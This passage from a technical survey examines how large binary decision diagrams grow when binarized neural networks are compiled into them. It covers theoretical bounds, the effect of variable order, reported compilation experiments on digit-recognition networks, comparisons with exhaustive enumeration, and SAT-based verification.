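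This hardness depends on very large numbers. Fast algorithms exist for subset sum when K grows only polynomially with n. Abío and colleagues say this is usually the case in constraints from industrial problems, and they expect those constraints to avoid exponentially large diagrams. Neurons with ±1 or 8-bit weights also have numbers small enough to avoid this hardness.

### A neuron that is large in every order

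Some neurons have exponentially large diagrams whatever the variable order. *On the Size of Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams Representing Threshold Functions* (Hosaka, Takenaga and Yajima, 1994) gives an example with k² inputs arranged in a k × k grid. Each weight, written in binary, has exactly two 1s, one marking the input's row and the other its column. The threshold is half the sum of all the weights, so switching on half the inputs in every row and column reaches it exactly.

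Abío and colleagues give the version of the proof that is easiest to follow. We read the inputs in any order and stop as soon as they come from k/2 different rows or k/2 different columns. If they reach k/2 rows first, we pick one input from each of these rows and leave the other inputs read so far at 0. Each of the 2^(k/2) settings of the chosen inputs then gives a different sum, because each row has its own binary digit.

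All the inputs read so far lie in k/2 rows and at most k/2 columns, so they fit within a quarter of the grid. Whatever their values, one can complete the grid by copying this quarter to the diagonally opposite one and putting its negation in the other two. Half the inputs in every row and column are then on, and the sum equals the threshold. With any smaller partial sum, the same completion falls short of the threshold. Two different partial sums therefore cannot share a node, and the level has at least 2^(k/2) nodes. The case where the columns come first is similar.

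For 64 inputs, k is 8 and the proof guarantees only a level with at least 16 nodes. It needs 1,600 inputs and weights close to 2^80 to guarantee a level with a million nodes. Takenaga, Nouzoe and Yajima prove a stronger bound in *Size and Variable Ordering of OBDDs Representing Threshold Functions*, with an exponent that grows almost in proportion to n instead of its square root. Either result rules out a general guarantee of small diagrams for neurons with arbitrary weights, but neither makes a large diagram likely for a neuron with 64 inputs and ordinary weights.

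### Pixels with more than one bit

Many networks read whole numbers in their first layer, such as 8-bit pixel values. *OBDD-Based Representation of Interval Graphs* (2013) describes a bound for a neuron that adds p such numbers of b bits each, with integer weights between −W and W. Its diagram has O(p²Wb) nodes if the variable order puts the lowest bit of every number first, then the second-lowest bits, and so on. The diagram then has to pass on only a carry from each bit position to the next, as in addition by hand. For a 28 by 28 image (784 pixels) with 8-bit values and weights of ±1, p²Wb is about 4.9 million.

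If the order instead takes all the bits of one pixel before those of the next, the diagram has to distinguish complete sums. After half the pixels, almost 100,000 sums are possible, and each needs its own node when the threshold lies in the middle of the range. With thousands of levels, the diagram for one neuron can have hundreds of millions of nodes.

### How the first layer limits a network

A similar argument gives a bound for whole networks. It is a derivation from the definition of a BNN, not a published theorem.

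Suppose the first layer has m neurons. After the first i inputs, each of them has between 0 and i true literals. The first i inputs affect the rest of the computation only through these m counts, because all later layers receive only the outputs of the first. Two settings of the first i inputs that give the same counts therefore lead to the same node. So the level after i inputs has at most

min(2^i, (i + 1)^m)

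nodes. The number of later layers doesn't appear in this formula. With 64 inputs and two first-layer neurons, the levels add up to at most about 89,000 nodes, even if a hundred more layers follow.

A tighter bound is possible because different counts can lead to the same result. After i of the n inputs have been read, a neuron that already has k true literals will fire regardless of the remaining inputs, and one with too few inputs left to reach k cannot fire. Otherwise, it needs between 1 and n − i more true literals to fire. Each neuron is therefore in one of at most n − i + 2 situations, which is fewer than i + 1 in the second half of the order.

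| First-layer neurons | Limit from the counts alone | Limit after dropping counts that no longer matter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89,000 | 25,000 |
| 5 | 12 billion | 450 million |
| 10 | 5 × 10^18 | 8 × 10^13 |

These figures are for 64 inputs. With five neurons, a diagram of the guaranteed maximum size might just fit into the memory of a large computer, but with ten it would be far too large. Changing any one input changes every neuron's count by exactly 1, so all the counts switch between odd and even together. Taking this into account as well lowers the ten-neuron bound somewhat, to a few trillion nodes, or around 50 terabytes at 16 bytes per node.

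Neurons with low thresholds require fewer nodes. If each of the ten neurons needs only three true literals, its count can stop at "three or more". Each count then has four possible values, so each level has at most 4^10 nodes, or about a million.

The bound also applies during construction, because every intermediate diagram, whatever its layer, represents a function of the first-layer outputs. With two first-layer neurons, no neuron at any depth has a diagram of more than about 25,000 nodes, so the program will not run out of memory partway through. The general estimate for combining diagrams multiplies their sizes at each step, so it does not guarantee that memory will suffice.

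The closest published result is in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025). To compute exact SHAP values, which divide a model's output among its inputs, the paper converts BNNs into tensor trains. A tensor train is a chain of small tables, one per input, whose product is the network's output. The size of the link between neighbouring tables corresponds to the number of nodes at one level of a diagram. In this construction, each first-layer neuron has a counter that stops at the neuron's threshold. The conversion takes time proportional to R^W times a polynomial, where R is the threshold and W is the network's width. The paper concludes that width, rather than depth, is the bottleneck.

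They also prove that the problem is hard even with a single hidden layer, if that layer can be wide. Their proof starts from a formula that is an AND of clauses, each of which is an OR of three literals. One hidden neuron per clause fires when at least one of its three literals is true, and the output neuron fires when all the hidden neurons do. Counting the inputs that satisfy such formulas is #P-hard (at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, and probably harder). A program that could quickly build the diagram of every network with one hidden layer could also count these inputs quickly. However, the proof uses a sparse network, in which each hidden neuron ignores all but three inputs, and weights of ±1 do not allow that.

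### Local filters

The bound on counts is pessimistic when each neuron reads only a few neighbouring inputs. Suppose 64 inputs are arranged in a row, and each of 60 first-layer neurons reads a different window of five adjacent inputs. One output neuron counts how many of these neurons fire.

When the diagram reads the inputs from left to right, most neurons don't need a separate count. For neurons whose windows have been fully read, only the number that fired still matters. Neurons whose windows are entirely unread have not started. The remaining windows are partly read, and the last four inputs read determine their state. Each level therefore has at most 16 × 61 = 976 nodes, and the whole diagram has at most about 62,000. If all 60 neurons read every input, the bound from counts would be no better than 2^i at almost every level. Adding more filters over the same windows increases only the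 range of the final count.

This limit grows with depth, unlike the bound for fully connected layers. If a second layer of width-five windows reads the outputs of the first, each of its neurons depends on nine inputs, and the diagram has to keep track of the last eight inputs instead of four. Each further layer adds four more inputs to track, which multiplies the limit by 16.

In a two-dimensional image the cut is longer. With 3 by 3 filters and an order that goes row by row, the unfinished windows depend on the last two rows and two more pixels. On an 8 by 8 image, that is 18 pixels and at most 262,144 combinations, times the final count. On a 28 by 28 image it is 58 pixels, and 2^58 is far too many. (The true number of nodes may be much lower, because different pixel values often give the same partial counts.)

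A general measure for logical formulas is pathwidth, which is defined on a graph whose points are the variables and whose connections join variables that occur in the same clause. The pathwidth is small if the variables can be lined up so that few connections cross any cut in the line. As de Colnet and colleagues recount, a formula with n variables and pathwidth p has a diagram with O(n · 2^p) nodes. *Connecting Width and Structure in Knowledge Compilation (Extended Version)* (2017) describes a good variable order in similar terms, as one that does not split too many clauses.

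Sparse connections do not guarantee a small diagram. The same 2017 work cites families of formulas with short clauses, in which each variable occurs only a few times, whose diagrams are exponential in every order. De Colnet and colleagues show that this is typical of random formulas with enough clauses. For random clauses of two unnegated variables, such as "x1 or x4", drawn from n variables, the diagram is almost certainly of polynomial size if there are fewer than n/2 clauses, and almost certainly exponential if the number exceeds n/2 by some fixed proportion. It becomes exponential because every order can be cut at a point where many clauses with no variables in common have one variable on each side. If x1, x2 and x3 come before the cut and their partners after it, the diagram needs up to eight nodes to record which partners still have to be 1.

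When the formula is translated into a network, each clause becomes a hidden neuron that reads two random inputs and fires if either is 1, and the output neuron fires only if all the hidden neurons do. With 1,000 inputs, the change comes at around 500 hidden neurons. The theorem applies as n grows without limit, so it does not give a node count for a network of that size. It suggests, though, that randomly removing connections from a network is a poor way to obtain a small diagram.

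### Choosing the variable order

Variable order can determine whether a diagram's size grows linearly or exponentially with the number of inputs. One example is a function of 64 inputs, grouped into 32 pairs, that is 1 exactly when every pair contains at least one 1. If the members of each pair are adjacent in the order, the diagram needs two nodes per pair, or 64 in all. If the first members of all the pairs come before all the second members, the diagram has to record which of the 32 first members were 0, and it needs 2^33 − 2 nodes, about 8.6 billion. Hosaka and colleagues cite the same effect for a circuit that compares two n-bit numbers, whose diagram is linear in size when the numbers' bits alternate and exponential when all the bits of one number come first. Keeping pairs adjacent also helps with the inner product of two bit vectors, for which *OBDDs and (Almost) k-wise Independent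 Random Variables* (2015) gives a diagram of width 2.

For a single BNN neuron, every variable order gives a diagram of the same size. Negating the inputs that have weight −1 makes all the weights +1, and only swaps the two branches at each node that tests a negated input. The neuron then outputs 1 exactly when at least k of its n inputs are true, so exchanging any two inputs changes nothing. The diagram is a grid of k(n − k + 1) nodes.

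Order begins to matter when several neurons share inputs. Two inputs are interchangeable if they have the same weight in every first-layer neuron, or opposite weights in every one. There is only one kind of input with one neuron, but there can be up to 2^(m−1) kinds with m neurons, and the size of the diagram depends on how the order mixes them. The limits derived from the counts still hold for every order. For two first-layer neurons and 64 inputs, even the worst order gives fewer than about 25,000 nodes. A bad order increases the size most in a wide network with local connections, where it can separate inputs from the same window.

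With unequal weights, the size of the diagram for even one neuron can depend heavily on the variable order. Hosaka and colleagues give an example whose 64-input version has the weights 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2^31, each used twice, and the threshold 2^32 − 1. If the order puts one copy of every weight before all the second copies, the middle level has 2^32 nodes, one for each possible sum of the first copies. If the two copies of each weight are adjacent, no level has more than three nodes. Sorting by weight puts the copies together here, but Takenaga, Kaneda and Yajima, in *Variable Ordering and the Size of Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*, recall another neuron for which going from the largest weight to the smallest gives an exponentially larger diagram than the best order.

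Finding the best variable order is computationally hard. *Improving the variable ordering of OBDDs is NP-complete* (Bollig and Wegener, 1996) shows that, given a diagram, deciding whether another order would reduce it to at most s nodes is NP-complete. *The Nonapproximability of OBDD Minimization* (Sieling, 1998) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a constant factor of the smallest size, however large the constant.

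Programs therefore use heuristics, most commonly sifting. The program moves one variable step by step through every position in the order, leaves it where the diagram was smallest, and then does the same with the next variable. Each step swaps two neighbouring variables, which affects only two levels of the diagram, so it takes little computation. But because sifting moves one variable at a time, it can miss an improvement that requires moving several together.

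Takenaga, Kaneda and Yajima calculated how much one such move can change the size of a diagram. For a general function, moving a variable to a later position can square the size, so a long sift may pass through very large intermediate diagrams. For a single neuron with any weights, reversing the whole order changes the size by at most n − 1 nodes, and moving one variable to any position at most doubles or halves it. The diagram for the neuron with doubled weights has more than four billion nodes in its worst order and about 160 in the good one, so getting from one order to the other takes at least 25 moves.

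A program can also choose the variable order before it builds the diagram. Model checkers often use a dependency matrix, with one row per event, one column per variable, and a mark wherever the event reads or changes the variable. They rearrange the columns so that the marks in each row lie close together. For a network, each row can represent a first-layer neuron. With local filters on a line of inputs, this method recovers the natural order even if the inputs were shuffled. In a fully connected layer every entry has a mark, so rearranging the columns has no effect. The inputs then differ only in the signs of their weights.

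### Functions that no order helps

Some familiar functions have exponentially large diagrams in every variable order. One is the middle bit of the product of two binary numbers, which Hosaka and colleagues cite as a known case. Another is the hidden weighted bit function, which counts the 1s among its inputs and outputs the input at that position, so if there are five 1s, the output is x5. After half the inputs have been read, the output may be almost any of those bits, depending on how many 1s are still to come. The diagram therefore has to record a large share of them.

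A small network can compute the hidden weighted bit function. Its first layer has n neurons that count the inputs equal to 1, one for each threshold from 1 to n, and n neurons that copy the inputs to the next layer. The second layer has one neuron for each position, which fires if the count equals that position and the input there is 1. The output neuron fires if any second-layer neuron does. The network has about 3n neurons, but its diagram has exponentially many nodes.

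Other kinds of diagram are sometimes smaller. *SDDs are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs* (2016) presents a family of functions that includes the hidden weighted bit function as a special case. BDDs for this family are exponentially large under every variable order, while SDDs grow only as n³. But SDDs cannot be small for most functions either, because the counting argument applies to any notation.

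For closed loops, the diagram of the reachable set can be large even when the policy's diagram is small. Ferrara, Liberatore and Schaerf (2010), in *On the size of data structures used in symbolic model checking*, proved that for some systems the diagrams used in model checking must grow faster than any polynomial. Their proof covers every variable order and many types of diagram, including ADDs. It assumes that certain complexity classes differ, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved.

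### Bounds and trained weights

An upper bound can show that a network is easy to compile, but not that it is hard. Suppose the ten first-layer neurons in a 64-input network have the same weights and differ only in their thresholds. The bound for ten neurons is 8 × 10^13, but all ten share a single count, so level i has at most i + 1 nodes and the complete diagram has at most 2,080. Trained neurons are rarely this alike, but they may be similar, or later layers may ignore some of their differences. The bound does not reflect any resulting reduction in size because it uses only the number of neurons.

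Worst-case results have the opposite weakness. They prove that some function in a class is hard, but that function may look nothing like a trained network. The neuron by Hosaka and colleagues needs weights that training is unlikely to produce, and the hidden weighted bit function needs a precise arrangement of thresholds. The theorem on random formulas comes closer to describing a typical case, but training does not choose connections at random, and there is no reason to expect it to favour small diagrams either. For wide first layers, theory allows diagram sizes from a few thousand nodes to more than any computer can store, and the only way to find out where actual networks fall is to compile them.

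The size also depends on which inputs the diagram has to cover. If a check concerns only a Hamming ball, no level can have more nodes than there are inputs in the ball, plus one for everything outside, however complicated the network is. For a black-and-white image with 784 pixels and at most three changed pixels, the ball contains about 80 million inputs. A diagram of that size may be feasible, but so is enumeration, which would take little more than a minute at a million inputs per second. With six changed pixels, there are about 3 × 10^14 inputs, and enumeration at the same speed would take ten years. A diagram is then feasible only if the network's structure keeps it far smaller than the ball.

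## Experiments that compile networks into diagrams

Several groups have compiled trained networks into diagrams and measured the diagrams. Most of this work dates from 2019 to 2023 and uses networks that recognise small black-and-white images of handwritten digits. Most of the studies do not compare compilation with explicit enumeration.

The enumeration times estimated below assume a rate of either 1 million or 100 million inputs per second. Jia and Rinard measured roughly the lower rate on one core with a conventional network. The higher rate is plausible for a small BNN on several cores, because up to 64 binary inputs fit into one machine word and evaluating a neuron takes little more than an exclusive-or, an instruction that counts 1s, and a comparison.

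### Learning a diagram by asking questions

Shih, Darwiche and Choi (2019) treated the network as a black box and learned its diagram from two types of query. A membership query returns the network's output on one input. An equivalence query checks whether the current draft of the diagram agrees with the network on every input in a chosen region. A satisfiability (SAT) solver answers the equivalence query by searching for an input on which the two differ. If it finds one, the learner corrects the draft and repeats the query.

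*Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports results for this method on a network with 64 inputs, five hidden neurons and two outputs. The network distinguishes 8 by 8 images of the digits 0 and 8 with 94% accuracy. Each diagram covered a Hamming ball around an image of a 0, an 8 or a smile. All images that differed from the 0 in at most five pixels got the same label, so that diagram was a single node and took under two seconds to learn. At radius 7, the diagram had 2,202 nodes and took 37 minutes. Around the smile, the diagram for radius 5 had 12,297 nodes and took seven hours, and the one for radius 6 did not finish within the eight-hour limit.

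The ball of radius 5 contains 8.3 million images, which a program could enumerate in about eight seconds at the slower rate. Building a diagram with n nodes takes n equivalence queries, each of which calls the SAT solver, and about 6n² membership queries. For 12,297 nodes, that is some 900 million membership queries, about a hundred times the number of images in the ball.

Most of this computing time came from treating the network as a black box. When Zhang and colleagues built diagrams for the same network directly from its weights, the ball of radius 5 around the smile took less than a tenth of a second, and radius 7 took half a second.

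### A convolutional network on 16 by 16 images

Shi and colleagues compiled networks over all 2^256 possible 16 by 16 black-and-white images. They trained a convolutional network with smooth activations, then replaced the activations with step functions. The weights remained real numbers.

The first layer moves a 3 by 3 filter across the image in steps of two pixels, which gives a 7 by 7 grid of bits. The second moves a 2 by 2 filter across that grid, again in steps of two, which gives a 3 by 3 grid. One neuron takes these nine bits as input and classifies the image as one of two digits. For the digits 0 and 1, the network was 98.74% accurate, and its SDD had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges.

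The architecture explains much of this small size. No neuron has more than nine inputs, so the diagram of a single neuron is small whatever its real weights are. Each of the nine bits in the second grid depends on a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and neighbouring patches share only one row or column. An SDD can therefore represent the patches almost separately and then combine the nine bits.

The filters also never pass on the last three rows and columns of the image, so at most 13 by 13 pixels, or 169, can affect the output. The effective input space therefore contains 2^169 images. Shi and colleagues noticed these unused borders, and they used the SDD to find another unused block nearer the middle. Its pixels feed only one second-layer output, which has no effect on the final neuron. Even 2^169 images are far too many to enumerate, so this is a clear success for compilation.

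However, the recognition task was easy. In a separate experiment, a single neuron that read all 256 pixels, with its weights cut to two digits, distinguished 0 from 1 with 98.6% accuracy. The result is therefore weak evidence about networks that need many interacting neurons.

The diagram revealed behaviour that testing would probably have missed. For one image of a 0, it showed that three white pixels guaranteed the label 0 whatever the other 253 pixels were. Shi and colleagues kept those three pixels and filled in the rest to look like a 1, and the network still labelled the image 0.

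They also trained two networks with the same architecture but different random starting values to distinguish 1 from 2. One was 98.18% accurate and had an SDD of 1,298 nodes, while the other was 96.93% accurate and had one of 203 nodes, so architecture alone did not determine the size of the SDD.

To compare the robustness of the two networks, the researchers took the set of images with a given label and repeatedly removed every image that one pixel flip could take out of the remaining set. An image removed in round k needs a minimum of k flips to change its label. Counting the images removed in each round gives the exact average of this minimum over all 2^256 images, which was 11.77 flips for the more accurate network and 3.62 for the other.

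These averages mostly reflect images that look like noise, because nearly all 256-pixel images look like random dots. On the test images the averages were 4.47 and 2.61, so the gap was much smaller but in the same direction.

### Weight precision

A neuron that takes the whole image as input is harder to compile when its weights are real numbers. Shi and colleagues trained single neurons on the 256 pixels, kept between one and five decimal digits of each weight, and built the corresponding BDDs. BDD size grew exponentially with the number of decimal digits. At five digits, compilation ran out of memory for all ten neurons trained on 0 versus 1.

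This agrees with the bound for integer weights, which each additional decimal digit makes about ten times larger.

Extra digits of precision in the weights added almost no accuracy. One digit gave about 97.8%, and two gave the 98.6% mentioned above. The averages over all 45 pairs of digit classes followed a similar pattern. Anyone who wants a compact diagram can therefore round the weights first, provided that they also deploy the rounded neuron.

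### From weights to a diagram, layer by layer

The tool BDD4BNN, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, reads the weights of a BNN and translates the network layer by layer, rather than learning from queries. They tested it on fully connected networks with up to 784 inputs and four hidden layers.

The program begins with a diagram of the input region. A Hamming ball of radius r is a cardinality constraint, since at least n − r of the n pixels must agree with the central image. For each first-layer neuron, the program builds the grid for its cardinality constraint, adds a new variable for the neuron's output, and requires that variable to be true exactly when the constraint holds. It then joins these conditions and the input region with AND. The resulting relation pairs every input in the region with the first layer's outputs.

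Suppose the region consists of the input A = B = C = 1 and the three inputs that differ from it in one bit. One neuron fires when at least two of A, B and not-C are 1, and another fires when at least one of A, B and C is 1. The first neuron fires on some of these four inputs and the second fires on all of them, so only two of the four output pairs can occur.

To find these pairs, the program uses the quantifier ∃ to remove the input variables from the relation, just as a model checker does when it computes an image. It then builds the second layer only for outputs that the first can produce, a step Zhang and colleagues call input propagation. Next, it joins the relations of the two layers and removes the variables between them, which again links the inputs directly to the newest outputs.

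At the last layer, the program builds a separate diagram for each of the ten digits. The network chooses a digit if that digit beats the other nine, so each diagram is the AND of nine comparisons, joined to the relation for the hidden layers. The final diagram for a digit contains exactly the inputs in the region that the network labels as that digit.

In the 2023 version, Zhang and colleagues measured how much the individual steps matter on a network with 100 inputs, hidden layers of 50 and 20 neurons, and ten outputs. With input propagation, the program compiled the network over a ball of radius 2 in 0.4 seconds. Without it, the program did not finish within the limits of eight hours and 256 GB. The ball contains only 5,051 images, so the first layer can produce at most 5,051 different outputs. Without propagation, the second layer has to cover all 2^50 possible outputs of the first.

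The order of the AND operations also affects the running time. For a 100:100:50:10 network at radius 4, recursively splitting the neurons into halves and joining the results took 1,599 seconds, while adding one neuron at a time took 6,319 seconds.

This construction can run out of memory even when the final function is very simple. The relation for the first layer has to specify the output of every neuron in that layer, including neurons that later layers don't use. Each level of the relation's diagram therefore has to distinguish nearly all the combinations of partial counts that can occur in the region.

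Zhang and colleagues used one fixed order for the input variables, row by row from left to right, and placed each layer's inputs before its outputs. The measurements therefore do not show how much a better order could save.

### All inputs of a small network

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tried to compile five networks over their complete input spaces, using one core with 128 GB of memory and an eight-hour limit. The two networks for 4 by 4 images, with 65,536 inputs each, took 0.8 and 28 seconds to compile. Enumerating all the inputs of one such network at the slower rate would take less than a tenth of a second.

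The largest network compiled was 36:15:10:10, for 6 by 6 images. Compiling it took 10,925 seconds (about three hours) and 153 million nodes, or one node for every 450 possible inputs. The 2023 version, which counts only the ten final diagrams, also reports 153 million nodes, about 15 million per class. An arbitrary function of 36 variables typically needs more than a billion nodes, so the network has considerable structure.

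Enumerating the 2^36 inputs would take about 19 hours at the slower rate and 11 minutes at the faster one. The two methods take the same time when enumeration runs at 6.3 million inputs per second. A carefully written program for such a small network should exceed that rate on a single core, so the 2021 result does not extend what exhaustive checking could already do.

The 2023 version did better by spreading the diagram operations over 39 parallel workers on a machine with 20 cores. It compiled the same network in 111 seconds, and enumeration would have to process 620 million inputs per second to match this. A fast enumeration program might achieve roughly that rate on the same 20 cores, so the two methods would take about the same time.

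Further queries on a finished diagram can also run in seconds, whereas an enumeration program has to start again or store its results. Storing four bits for each of the 2^36 outputs takes 34 GB, while the diagrams take about 2.4 GB, assuming 16 bytes per node.

The 64:10:10 network, which takes 8 by 8 images, timed out in both versions. This is unsurprising because the bound for ten first-layer neurons allows a diagram far too large for memory. Enumerating all 2^64 inputs is also infeasible.

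These networks were also poor classifiers. The 36-input network classified 27% of the test digits correctly and the 64-input network 49%, compared with about 10% for guessing. Low accuracy does not invalidate the timings, but it means the fully connected networks compiled over all inputs were too small to be useful. The convolutional networks of Shi and colleagues were accurate, but each distinguished only two digits.

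### Balls around one image

BDD4BNN handled much larger networks when it covered only a Hamming ball. Zhang and colleagues used ten test images, one of each digit, and radii from 2 to 6. The table gives the average time in seconds and, in brackets, the number of images on which the program ran out of time or memory.

| Network | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 4 | r = 5 | r = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64:10:10 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 2.9 |
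| 100:50:10 | 0.25 | 4.2 | 109 | 2,293 | 17,811 (5) |
| 100:50:20:10 | 0.14 | 2.0 | 45 | 1,147 | 12,491 (1) |
| 100:50:30:30:10 | 0.30 | 4.9 | 101 | 1,910 | 20,484 (5) |
| 100:100:10 | 0.65 | 23 | 653 | 17,399 (1) | none finished |
| 100:100:50:10 | 2.0 | 63 | 1,429 | 17,039 (4) | none finished |
| 784:30:50:50:50:10 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 12 | 238 |
| 784:50:50:50:50:10 | 12 | 13 | 17 | 403 | 11,058 (1) |

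Width mattered more than depth. At radius 4, doubling the hidden layer of the 100:50:10 network multiplied the time by six. Inserting a layer of 20 neurons before the output more than halved the original time, perhaps because choosing among the ten classes then requires comparing sums over 20 neurons instead of 50. An extra layer does not always help, though. The 100:100:50:10 network took about twice as long as the 100:100:10 network. The overall pattern still matches the theoretical bound.

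The size of a ball, unlike the compilation time, depends only on the number of pixels and the radius:

| Pixels | Radius | Images in the ball | Enumeration at 10^6 per second | Enumeration at 10^8 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6 | 83 million | 83 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| 100 | 4 | 4.1 million | 4 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| 100 | 5 | 79 million | 79 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| 100 | 6 | 1.27 billion | 21 minutes | 13 seconds |
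| 784 | 4 | 1.6 × 10^10 | 4.4 hours | 2.6 minutes |
| 784 | 5 | 2.5 × 10^12 | 28 days | 6.8 hours |
| 784 | 6 | 3.2 × 10^14 | 10 years | 37 days |

For the networks with 100 inputs, enumeration would have beaten BDD4BNN at every radius, even at the slower rate. Enumerating the 1.27 billion images at radius 6 would take one core 21 minutes, but BDD4BNN failed on 31 of the 50 combinations of network and image. The diagrams compressed very little here. For the 100:50:20:10 network at radius 2, the program held 6,147 nodes to describe 5,051 images. At radius 6 it held 172 million nodes, about one for every seven images.

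The results for 784 inputs are very different. The 784:30:50:50:50:10 network, which recognised 88% of the test digits, took four minutes on average at radius 6 and used 2.9 million diagram nodes for 3.2 × 10^14 images. Enumerating those images would take over a month even at 100 million per second. That rate is optimistic for so many inputs, unless the program moves between similar images and only adjusts the neurons' counts.

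A simple estimate suggests why the larger images are easier. Each flipped pixel changes a first-layer neuron's count by only 1, so six flips cannot change the output of a neuron whose count is more than six away from its threshold. If the weights were random and every threshold lay in the middle, counts would typically differ from the threshold by about 14 for 784 inputs and about 5 for 100 inputs. Around a third of the neurons could then change within the ball on the large images, and around three quarters on the small ones.

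That would leave about 10 active neurons out of 30 in the 784:30:50:50:50:10 network and about 77 out of 100 in a network such as 100:100:10. Trained weights are not random, so these numbers are only a guide. But a neuron whose output cannot change is a constant and drops out of the computation.

For eight of the ten larger images, the network gave the same label to every image differing from it in at most six pixels. For the 784:50:50:50:50:10 network at radius 3, Zhang and colleagues report that the diagram for the predicted class averaged 3,125 nodes on seven images without any misclassified neighbours. The ball alone needs a grid of 781 × 4 = 3,124 nodes plus an end node, which is the same total, so the final diagram represented only the ball.

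Compilation can also give exact numbers when a ball is not uniform. At radius 4 around an image of a 1, the network with 30 first-layer neurons classified 2,762,267,796 of the 15.7 billion images as a 2 and all the others correctly. (Such exact counts also served to check an approximate counting method, which was usually far slower.)

The advantage depends on both large images and a narrow first layer. Increasing the first layer from 30 to 50 neurons raised the average time at radius 6 from four minutes to three hours. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues added a 784:100:10 network, which was 85% accurate. With 39 workers, their program averaged 33 minutes on the nine images it completed at radius 4, compared with 2.6 minutes for fast enumeration. At radius 5, it ran out of time or memory on eight of the ten images.

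They also tested regions in which certain pixels could vary freely while the others stayed fixed. With 25 free pixels, the 100:100:50:10 network took more than four hours in the 2021 tests, while enumerating all 34 million inputs takes about 34 seconds at the slower rate. With 30 free pixels, or about a billion inputs, neither network with 100 first-layer neurons finished on any image. The 784-input network with 30 first-layer neurons took 41 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for enumeration at the faster rate.

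### Going through general-purpose tools

A network can also be translated into an ordinary logical formula, which a general compiler then converts into a diagram. Zhang and colleagues tried this on four networks, using balls of radius 2, 3 and 4 around one image. The formulas contained between 340,000 and 5.8 million variables, most introduced by the translation. All twelve attempts ran out of time, although some balls contained only 5,051 images. Their own program, which follows the layers of the network, solved the same cases.

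Bertossi and León (2023), in *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers*, avoided the additional variables by writing their network as an AND of clauses in its inputs only. The network has one hidden layer of 13 neurons and predicts from 13 binary features whether houses in a district of California are expensive. Building the formula, using a SAT solver to simplify it after each step, took 1.3 hours and gave 2,391 clauses. Converting it through an SDD into a circuit of 18,671 nodes then took less than a second.

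The network has only 2^13 = 8,192 possible inputs. A program could run the network on all of them and almost immediately reduce the resulting table to a BDD of at most 1,277 nodes, so the 1.3 hours were avoidable. The BDD's size is not directly comparable to the circuit's, which is measured in logic gates.

The circuit was still useful because Bertossi and León wanted the SHAP score of each input. Computing these scores for 100 districts took 4.2 minutes with the circuit and 7.7 hours with the defining formula. The fast algorithm they used on the circuit also works on BDDs, so they could have had the same benefit without the computationally demanding translation.

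FANNet, a framework from 2020, checks the network with a general model checker instead. It starts with one input, adds every combination of noise within a given range, and tests whether the label changes. The networks have ordinary numerical activations and are not BNNs.

FANNet used explicit-state model checking, which generates states one by one. Naseer, Hasan and Shafique (2023) explain in *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation* that n combinations of noise and C classes give a model with 1 + nC states and nC(nC + 1) transitions. If each of 20 inputs either receives noise or does not, n is about a million. With two classes, the model then has about two million states and more than four trillion transitions. Plain enumeration would need only about a million runs of the network, which take about a second at the slower rate.

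Naseer and colleagues' successor to FANNet uses symbolic and bounded model checking, so it represents the noise as a set of variables instead of a list of states. It also splits large input ranges into smaller ones. They report that it was up to 8,000 times faster than FANNet and could handle networks with about 80 times as many parameters.

This speed-up is not evidence for decision diagrams in particular, because bounded model checking usually passes its formulas to a SAT solver or a similar program, and "symbolic" can refer to formulas as well as diagrams. The model also does not test what BDD-based model checking does best. The label of a fixed input does not change once the network has computed it, so a check of limited depth is complete, and an algorithm such as saturation has no long sequence of steps to shorten.

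## SAT solvers and model counters on the same networks

A SAT solver can also check every input in a region without listing them. It takes one formula, which is true when the input lies in the region, every neuron's output is computed correctly from its weights and inputs, and the network's output is wrong. Any values that satisfy the formula include a counterexample. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the property holds for the whole region. The solver builds no diagram of the network, so it avoids the memory problem that stops many compilations, but with no diagram to reuse, it must run a new search for each question.

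### What each kind of question costs

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is an NP problem, because running the network once is enough to check a proposed counterexample. Model counting, which asks how many counterexamples there are, is harder. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) proved that model counting is #P-hard for BNNs. It showed how to turn any logical formula into a BNN and a property, so that each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one input with the property.

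Random sampling often gives a good estimate, but it fails when counterexamples are rare. If one input in 10^12 is a counterexample, a million random inputs will almost certainly include none, and the result will be the same as for a network with no counterexamples.

Average robustness is even harder to compute. Shi and colleagues computed it as the average number of pixel flips needed to change a label. Deciding whether a single image needs more than three flips requires checking every image within three flips of it, and the average requires such a decision for every possible image.

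A finished diagram makes both tasks much easier. According to Zhang and colleagues, compiling a BNN takes a lot of computation but later queries usually take little, whereas translating it for a SAT solver takes little computation but counting takes a lot. Compilation therefore makes most sense for someone who needs counts or has many questions about the same region.

### From neurons to clauses

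A standard SAT solver accepts only clauses, so each neuron's cardinality constraint must be translated into clauses. Narodytska and colleagues used sequential counters, which add variables for partial counts. For the neuron that fires when at least two of A, B and not-C are true, one new variable stands for "at least one of A and B is true" and another for "both A and B are true". The neuron fires if A and B are both true, or if at least one of them is true and C is false.

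These variables record the same partial counts as the nodes of the neuron's diagram. The two methods differ in how they combine neurons. A SAT formula lists the clauses of all the neurons, so its size grows in proportion to their number, and the solver explores their interactions only as far as the question requires. A diagram has to represent all the interactions within the region in advance.

Even so, the formulas are large. A sequential counter for n literals and a threshold of b needs about nb extra variables. For 500 neurons that each read 784 inputs and have thresholds near 392, the total is about 150 million extra variables.

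The solver repeatedly picks a variable, gives it a value and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it traces which choices were responsible and adds a clause that forbids that combination. This lets it cover a huge region without visiting each input. For images with 784 binary pixels, one learned clause about ten pixels rules out 2^774 images.

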